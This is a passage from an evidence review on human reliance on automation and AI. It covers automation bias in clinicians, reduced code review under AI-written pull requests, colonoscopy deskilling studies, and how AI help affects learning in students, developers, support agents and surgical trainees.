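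Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that these are mostly laboratory results from students. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants who weren't students, and one of those gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. The four show no consistent pattern. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own study, licensed nuclear power plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full plant simulator, with four levels of automated procedures. More automation improved the operators' situation awareness and made no difference to their routine performance or workload.

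That result contradicts the claim that automation generally reduces situation awareness, but the nuclear study did not measure the other half of the trade-off, which is how operators perform after returning to manual control. Only one of the four earlier experiments with non-students measured this, and it found no effect among air traffic controllers. The scoring method also ranks two conditions as different only if the difference is statistically significant. Studies of experts tend to be small, so they may score zero even when automation has an effect.

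The evidence therefore supports the trade-off reasonably well for people who learn a task in a few hours and then lose the machine's help. For professionals in complex workplaces, there is very little evidence either way about what happens after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that designers should not use the averages to predict how a control room crew will behave.

### Clinicians who follow a wrong answer

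Experiments on clinicians more often test single judgements than control of a process, so the clinician usually has nothing to take over. The risk is automation bias, which means following an aid's wrong advice or missing problems the aid doesn't flag.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong.

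Another experiment looked at cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without the system's prompts. Their median detection rate for the cancers it missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Seeing no prompts on an image seems to have reassured the readers.

Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, and no patient depended on the answers. They show that AI errors can mislead readers, but not how many cancers a screening programme would miss. A Swedish trial with 105,934 women, also in Sánchez's review, provides better evidence on that. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method of two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Readers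 may well have missed some cancers because the AI missed them, but it helped them find more than enough others to make up for it.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead even doctors who have been taught about AI. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, some received a language model's normal suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

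The problem may not be specific to machines. In another experiment, physicians given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. People who are unsure may give too much weight to advice from any source. An AI system would still make this happen more often, because it can give advice on every case.

### Reviewing twice as much code

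Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as much to check.

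Under this load, the share of the company's pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

This looks like complacency, but the most obvious signs of damage did not appear. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Perhaps much of the lost review had never caught anything important, or the automated reviewers caught the problems instead. But reversals are a crude measure that misses undiscovered defects, service incidents, and code that will be hard to maintain,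 and He and colleagues say they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. As with the approval rates for Claude Code, these figures can't show whether people were checking too little.

The reduced checking was also not specific to AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the rest. The AI-labelled requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging, but did not go through more rounds of revision. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. Differences between the projects or the comparisons could explain the disagreement, but neither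 finding fits the idea that reviewers routinely approve AI code with little checking.

Data from public code repositories suggest that whether a human reviews code depends more on who submits it than on whether AI was used. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The exception was a group of contributors the paper calls fleet operators. They already got less review than others in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any use of AI agents, and their review rate then fell from about 50% to below 30%.

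### Remedies

With an alarm, operators don't have to keep watching a process in which almost nothing happens. An alarm can work well when it is specific and reaches someone who can act. In a trial at four stroke centres, also in Sánchez's review, software detected blocked brain arteries on scans and alerted the team by group message. Clot removal began about 11 minutes sooner for the 243 treated patients, though the trial was too small to show whether they recovered better. An alarm that is often wrong can instead add to the work of checking, as with the sepsis model, where 88% of alerts were false.

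Bainbridge discusses several ways to keep operators alert and finds problems with each. An employer can require operators to log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An employer could also add artificial failures to give operators practice, but the operators would stop trusting the machine. That warning applies to any attempt to copy the variable program in Parasuraman's experiments. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thinks that only a reliable automatic response will work. She also thinks that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable.

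Adaptive automation shifts tasks between person and machine as demands change, so the operator does some of the work by hand. Parasuraman and colleagues tried a simple version on 24 young adults, who did three simulated flight tasks at once. They worked manually for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten minutes, then did everything manually again, repeating the cycle four times. With one task automated, people did better at steering and at watching the gauges. The benefit shrank with practice, and performance showed no lasting decline when people took back the automated task.

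These results are encouraging but are weak evidence about emergencies. Participants knew when each handover would come, had been away from the task for only ten minutes, and did not have to diagnose a failure. In a real cockpit, frequent handovers would also give pilots more mode changes to track. The experiment supports using short spells of automation to relieve a busy operator, but it did not test whether regular manual work improves takeover after hours of monitoring.

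Clinicians could also make their own judgement before they see the aid's answer. Seeing the answer first can pull their judgement towards it, whereas a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis at least has something to compare it with. Sánchez recommends that doctors work this way, treat the AI's output as one more piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. But the review presents the benefits as a hypothesis, and none of its main studies assigned some clinicians to judge first and others to see the answer first.

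The method also has a drawback that Bainbridge identified. She cites a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A clinic that requires an independent judgement on every case loses much of the time the aid was supposed to save. It could require one only for cases where a missed error would do the most harm, but staff would then have to identify those cases without relying on the aid.

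## Whether experienced workers lose skills they no longer use

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, after a machine takes over its use. It would weaken safeguards such as asking doctors for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses a separate term, never-skilling, for novices' failure to acquire the skill at all. Bainbridge assumed that unused skills fade, but few researchers have measured this in experienced people at work. In the best-known attempt, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found that after three months of using AI on some of their patients, Polish doctors detected fewer growths without it than they had before. Two later studies, from Japan and Norway, found no such decline.

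### Three reasons for doing worse without the machine

Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without the machine's help. One reason it can fall is skill decay, in which a person who has gone a long time without practice can no longer do some part of the task. For example, an accountant who has forgotten the steps of a calculation can recover them only through practice or retraining, not by trying harder.

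People may also do worse because they put in less effort. They can still do the task but hurry or look less carefully, perhaps because a good aid has made care seem unnecessary. Their performance should improve quickly once they have a reason to concentrate. People who are out of the loop may also do badly because their picture of the situation is out of date, though they might do well if they had been in control from the start.

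A fall in performance doesn't by itself show that workers have lost a skill. In Parasuraman's simulator experiments, people who had relied on a consistent monitoring program still lagged behind the others after the researchers switched it off. They were unlikely to have lost a skill in such a short time, so their attention had probably not fully returned to the gauges. To show skill decay, researchers would need to measure people's skills before automation, let them go without practice, and then test them on a new task that they are motivated to do well.

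### Pilots and accountants

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), research by Casner and colleagues (2014) indicates that pilots who use automation keep most of their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and that their minds wander more. If so, Bainbridge was right to worry about operators' knowledge but too pessimistic about their manual skills.

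Not all the evidence on manual skill is reassuring, however. Replying to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) about the Polish study, Budzyń and two co-authors cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as showing that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. The two findings are compatible if the loss is real but modest, or if it depends on how often a pilot still flies by hand. It is also unclear how much of the mental decline is skill decay. A pilot whose mind has wandered may fail to diagnose a fault because their understanding of the situation is out of date, even if they could easily have diagnosed it in a classroom.

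Forgetting is easier to recognise in office work. In a 2018 study, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team followed accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). Lack of effort or an outdated picture of the situation would not explain that very well. However, the study covers only one group after a very long period of disuse, and it does not show how quickly they forgot or how long relearning would have taken.

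Margondai and colleagues also review research on older technologies. Habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years. However, an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The second result is based on far more people but has less to do with deskilling, because someone can stay mentally sharp while forgetting how to read a map or close a set of accounts by hand.

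### Nineteen doctors in Poland

Endoscopists examine the bowel by passing a camera through it and looking for growths while slowly pulling the camera back. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared ordinary, unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with unaided colonoscopies from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more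 than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

Before the software arrived, they found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If the software caused the drop, it probably didn't do so through skill decay. In the second period, the doctors did 734 examinations with the software and 648 without it, so they were still practising unaided detection on nearly half their patients. People with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget that skill in three months under those conditions. An out-of-date picture of the situation doesn't explain the drop any better, because the software was off from the start of the day.

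The remaining explanations are reduced effort or a change in how the doctors searched. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on the software may have made them "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using a polyp detector. Someone used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp with a box might keep searching that way when the software is off. The experiment measured eye movements with the detector in use but did not test whether the habit persisted afterwards.

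In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. This is sensible, and becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is off or wrong. They also present the Polish results as evidence that reallocation is already happening, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure where the doctors' attention went.

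### Whether the patients changed

The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on the doctor's skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62 in the first), and younger people have fewer adenomas.

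An example with invented rates shows how large a change in age would be needed. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 35% of older patients and 20% of younger ones, and never get any better or worse. If 56% of patients are older, the overall rate is

0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × 20% = 28.4%

To bring it down to 22.4%, the older share would have to fall to 16%:

0.16 × 35% + 0.84 × 20% = 22.4%

The actual gap in detection rates between the age groups was wider. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to explain the whole drop in detection. The median ages suggest that it fell by around six points, which would lower the detection rate by a little over one point. The share of men, who have more adenomas than women, rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which would raise the rate by about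 half a point. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after doctors began using the software.

Age and sex therefore explain little, but the patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some such difference probably remains after the adjustment. She also notes that the article does not make clear whether all the patients examined without AI in the second period were randomly assigned to that group.

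The examinations done with the software give another reason to suspect that the patients had changed. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved without help a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about a fifth. With the same doctors and similar patients, the rate should therefore have risen to about 34%. Either the doctors had become worse even with the software on, or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find.

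Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group had also been using it and did worse than usual without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI. The second explanation accounts for the low rates both with and without the software, and it doesn't require the doctors to have changed. A comparison with similar centres that never installed the software would have helped to decide between the two explanations, because their rates should also have dropped if the patients had changed.

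### Other objections, and the case for the finding

The centres had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Doctors who hurry find less, whatever their skill. Withdrawal times would have helped to separate the possible causes. Shorter times would suggest reduced effort or a busier schedule, while unchanged times would make a loss of skill or a poorer search pattern more plausible.

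Critics also point to the study's other measures, which did not fall significantly, and Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with real skill loss. These measures are weaker evidence against skill loss than they appear. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate. The fall missed statistical significance because the numbers vary so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but these are so rare that the confidence interval includes a change of nearly half in either direction. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to compare. They may have been missing mainly small growths, which would matter less to patients than the fall in the detection rate suggests.

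The drop was also concentrated in certain centres and doctors. Rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points at centres 1 and 3, which had started with the highest rates, and by much less at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell by only 2.9 points, with a confidence interval that includes no change. With so few doctors, a change in the patients or habits of three or four of them could produce much of the overall result.

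There are also good reasons to take the finding seriously. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. The researchers told The Hospitalist that this consistency "points to a genuine change in behavior". They chose short periods so that the doctors' skills would have little time to change for other reasons, but comparing the three months before with the three months after also meant comparing autumn with winter. Their reply to the letters describes the work as hypothesis-generating and calls for rigorous trials. That seems right, since the study gives a reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but a change in the patients could still account for much of the drop.

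### Japan and Norway

In a longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed 53 endoscopists at a Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had put detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The endoscopists did not get worse at unaided detection over the three years. Those who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others showed no significant change.

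These doctors, like the Polish ones, worked without the software while it was still in use for other patients, so the result directly challenges the Polish finding. But doctors can improve through ordinary practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the software. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that some of the researchers developed the software.

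The matching may not have worked perfectly either. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without the software, and also found more adenomas of 6 mm or larger in that group. One possible explanation, proposed in the letter, is that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But so large a difference in cancers could also mean that the patients in the two groups were not alike. If so, the detection rates in the unaided group are a less reliable guide to the doctors' skill.

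The best evidence on what happens after the aid is removed comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 endoscopists at three clinics who worked first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. They did 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the software was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Between the first and last periods, the rate rose for three of the six and fell for the other three.

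This is not strong evidence that no skill was lost. The best estimate for the experienced doctors is a loss of about one percentage point, but the confidence interval extends to a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a polyp. That would lower their rate from 28.3% to about 23%, a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The score also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are the easiest to overlook. And the software had not improved the experienced doctors' results while they were using it, so they may never have depended on it.

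Pedersen and colleagues, who include Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, suggest that both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. A temporary effect would fit reduced effort or a borrowed search habit much better than skill decay, because removing the software would not by itself restore a decayed skill. However, this explanation does not account for the Japanese doctors, who were still using the software and did not decline.

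Hospitals could test these explanations by introducing the software at different centres in random order and recording withdrawal times throughout. They could then remove it and keep measuring for several months. If doctors' unaided detection fell only while they were also using the software, and recovered soon after they stopped, the cause would be a change in attention rather than a lost skill.

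### What clinicians fear

Many more clinicians have reported worrying about deskilling than have been tested for it. The three colonoscopy studies measured 85 endoscopists in total. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of 1,163 US physicians were at least mildly concerned that AI would lead to a loss of skills.

The figure depends heavily on whose skills the question is about. In the same survey, 70% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned about the skills of medical students and junior doctors, but only 28% were as concerned about their own. Physicians with less than ten years in practice worried about their own skills more often than those with over 30 years (35% against 21%).

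Another survey, published in Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), found that 77% of 203 doctors and 70% of 152 nurses were concerned about deskilling. Scientific American reported these figures as the share who feared losing their own skills, but the survey asked about deskilling in general, and 68% of patients were concerned about it too. Wolters Kluwer also sells a medical reference service that clinicians use to check AI answers, so it has some commercial interest in this concern. In a third survey, reported by Diagnostic Imaging, only 39% of respondents were concerned about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skills.

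Most of these physicians have not yet handed over the kind of skill that the endoscopists did. In the American Medical Association's survey, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, but only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Their answers are therefore mostly predictions. Experience would not necessarily make them good judges of their own decline either, since endoscopists do not see the adenomas they miss. The difference between 70% and 28% could mean that physicians underestimate the risk to themselves, but it could equally reflect a reasonable belief that a skill built up over decades is harder to lose than one a trainee is still learning.

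How much a loss of skill would matter depends on how often clinicians have to work without the aid. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities that received detection software and fell slightly, from 51.8% to 51.1%, at those that did not. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that a quarter of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey worried about relying on the software too much. The study did not test how well endoscopists would have done without it. The health system has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities, so most of its patients will have an endoscopist who is using it. For them, a modest loss of unaided skill could matter less than the improvement in detection from the software, except when it fails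 or is unavailable.

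## Whether people learn a job when a machine does part of it

The endoscopists in the Polish study had decades of experience before any software helped them find polyps. Someone who starts a job with the software already in place doesn't have that skill to lose and may never acquire it. This is hard to detect from the quality of a beginner's work, because help can improve the work while the beginner learns less.

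*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Some used a chatbot that could supply answers, some used an AI tutor that encouraged them to work through the problem, and the rest had neither. Compared with the group without AI, practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as that group. A school that judged by practice scores alone would have concluded that both tools were teaching students a great deal.

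### What a finished answer replaces

Suppose a trainee bookkeeper's accounts don't balance. Working alone, she compares the entries, makes a wrong guess or two, and finds a payment she recorded twice. She has practised searching, seen one of her own errors, got feedback on her guesses, and discovered that she can solve a problem by persisting. If an AI system corrects the accounts, she gets the right result sooner but may miss all of this. Learning researchers call such obstacles "desirable difficulties" because they slow people down but make the learning last.

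She could also ask the system how bookkeepers usually trace an imbalance, and then trace it herself. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) explains that research on help-seeking separates requests for enough support to carry on from requests for the solution. Learners don't always notice which kind they are making. A clear explanation can make them feel they understand, and the students in Bastani's chatbot group did not recognise that their later performance had suffered.

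### Developers learning a programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this on 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, with written instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could write all the code correctly if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

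The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, scoring about 50% compared with 65% for the group without AI. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The AI group was only slightly faster, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 25, and that difference could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

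Errors may explain part of the gap. The median developer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Some were typing mistakes, but others, such as starting an operation and never waiting for its result, came from misunderstanding Trio. Developers who fixed the Trio errors themselves had to work out a concept that the quiz later tested, and the groups with and without AI differed most on the debugging questions. Developers also need debugging skills to check code that an AI system has written.

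Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
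| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33% and accounted for the whole deficit. But these developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The groups are also tiny. Developers who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, which suggests that thinking mattered more than time spent typing.

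In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot, after a stricter warning. For the main study, the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. The research comes from Anthropic's fellows programme. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

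### Giving up when the help disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people in total. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading-comprehension questions, and about half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-5 that had been given the answers to the fraction problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone. Participants could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on their score.

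| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The top row exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with an AI assistant could pass that test without knowing any arithmetic. The analysis left out 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more weak participants probably remained in the AI group. The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

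A real but smaller effect remains, but it may not be an effect on learning. The participants were adults doing school arithmetic, and they would not have forgotten how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. They may have missed some useful revision, or cared less once the help was gone. Liu and colleagues suggest that after getting answers in seconds, people find ordinary effort unusually slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Either could make people give up sooner, but the experiments tested neither. Participants could also skip problems without consequence, whereas an employee who abandons a task usually has to explain why.

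In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They later solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The people who asked for hints could have differed in other ways, so this gap doesn't show that hints are safe or that answers are harmful. The 37 people who reported not using the assistant solved 89%, while the people without access, who had also practised unaided, solved only 77%. Something other than AI use must have set those 37 apart, even though the groups had similar scores at the start.

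### Charging for help, or showing people how they use it

If people ask for help too readily, an obvious remedy is to charge for it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried this with 124 people who used logical rules to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, and then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, and each request cost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point, or about 1.5 or 2.7 cents.

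People asked the AI for help an average of 6.7 times when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. With practice, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order would be expected if easy help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference in requests, and the difference between cheap help and no AI, are significant only by a lenient test (one-sided, p < 0.10). In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had AI.

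People improved more when they spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help. The number of requests did not predict improvement. Each extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with an estimated 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. Someone who thinks for two minutes and then asks twice may therefore learn more than someone who asks once immediately. However, the researchers did not assign people to think for longer, so they cannot be sure that doing so caused the improvement, and the estimate's range of uncertainty extends nearly to zero.

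Maier and colleagues compared a points penalty with feedback in an experiment where 704 people practised ten fraction problems with an automated assistant, then took a six-question test without it. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only when someone explicitly asked for it. Some participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they had used guidance or no help, but only one point if they had asked for the full answer. Others saw a short message after each problem that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice and suggested something to watch in their understanding. Another group got both the penalty and the messages.

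The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would request a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about half (1.51). The effects look smaller as percentages. People with AI and no intervention asked for the full answer on 18% of problems and scored 62% on the test, while those with feedback alone asked on 13% and scored 67%. The effect on test scores is barely statistically significant, and only because the researchers had planned a one-sided significance test. The points scheme made people consult the assistant less but did not improve their scores. It may have discouraged them from seeking useful guidance as well as finished answers, although the points were also worth no money.

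Access to AI did no clear harm in this experiment. People who never had the assistant scored 65%, three percentage points more than those who had it without any intervention. One reason may be that fewer than 40% of this second group ever asked for a full answer. The researchers had also told the people with the assistant that they would take the final test without it, which gave them a reason to practise, whereas Liu and colleagues removed the assistant without warning. The result is still too uncertain to rule out a loss as large as the one in Liu's second experiment. The feedback group did about as well as people who had practised without AI, so the feedback may have prevented a loss, but there is no sign that AI and feedback together taught more than ordinary practice.

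### Customer-support agents during outages

Evidence from a workplace suggests the opposite. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an AI system that suggested replies during live chats. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. On average, agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced and least skilled resolved about 30% more.

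New agents started at about 1.8 resolved problems per hour. They took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 without AI and two months with it. This looks like faster learning, but an agent could get the same result by copying good suggestions, so the researchers call the pattern an "experience curve" instead of a learning curve.

System failures made it possible to tell whether agents were learning or only copying the AI's suggestions. The AI occasionally stopped making suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours, while customers kept writing in. If agents had only been copying, they should have returned to their old speed. Agents who had used the system for one month were not much faster during an outage than before they had AI. But those who had used it for three months finished their chats sooner than they used to, even without suggestions.

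The improvement appeared in agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not in those who often ignored them. Both groups had gained ordinary experience over the same months, so experience alone is an unlikely explanation. But the agents who followed the AI may have been keener to improve anyway.

The outage data have other weaknesses. Outages were rare and did not happen at random. Compared with the period before AI, chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages but only 10% to 15% shorter when the tool was working. Losing the tool is unlikely to have made agents faster, so the chats during outages probably differed in some way. The researchers also measured only how long these chats took, and a short chat doesn't always solve the customer's problem. The data support the claim that agents kept some of what they had learned, but not a precise estimate of how much.

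The agents who followed the most suggestions seem to have learned the most, but in the experiments, the people who asked for the most answers tended to learn the least. This may be because the tools showed them different things. The answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next, but a good reply to a customer gives an agent an approach to reuse, such as asking more questions at the start. The agent also sees how the customer reacts and soon has another chance to try it. Tsipursky gives a similar explanation for the difference between the support agents and Bastani's students, but calls it a hypothesis that still needs testing.

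The alternative to AI also differed, and a tool can more easily improve on poor teaching than on good practice. In the fraction experiments, people without AI practised on their own and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, which is a good way to learn. The support agents had brief weekly coaching, in which managers often just told them to improve a number, such as their time per chat.

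The agents' gains during outages were still barely visible after a month, so an experiment lasting an hour would have missed them. Not every support tool will teach its users. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an AI assistant raised customer ratings most for the lowest-rated agents. The highest-rated agents got lower ratings with it, and their customers came back more often with the same problem. The study measured work done with the assistant available, so it does not show whether agents learned over the long term.

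### Surgical trainees with nothing to do

A trainee can choose not to ask an AI system for the answer, but can't practise if the machine has removed the trainee's part of the job. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs someone to pull and hold tissue, usually a resident, a doctor training in the specialty. Residents start with these tasks and gradually take on more of the operation. The da Vinci surgical robot holds several instruments at once, which the surgeon controls from a console with hands and feet. This lets the surgeon work without the resident, although the robot makes no decisions about the operation.

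Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, observed robotic and open surgery at five hospitals over two years and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more for *Shadow Learning* (2018). He found that surgeons using a robot typically did most of the procedure themselves, mainly to save time and avoid mistakes. Residents got 10 to 20 times less practice with the robot than in open surgery, he says in Axios' *AI unready* (2019), and most left training "licensed to use it, but not practiced". The surgeons had good reasons to keep the controls in any given operation, and the patient may well have been better off.

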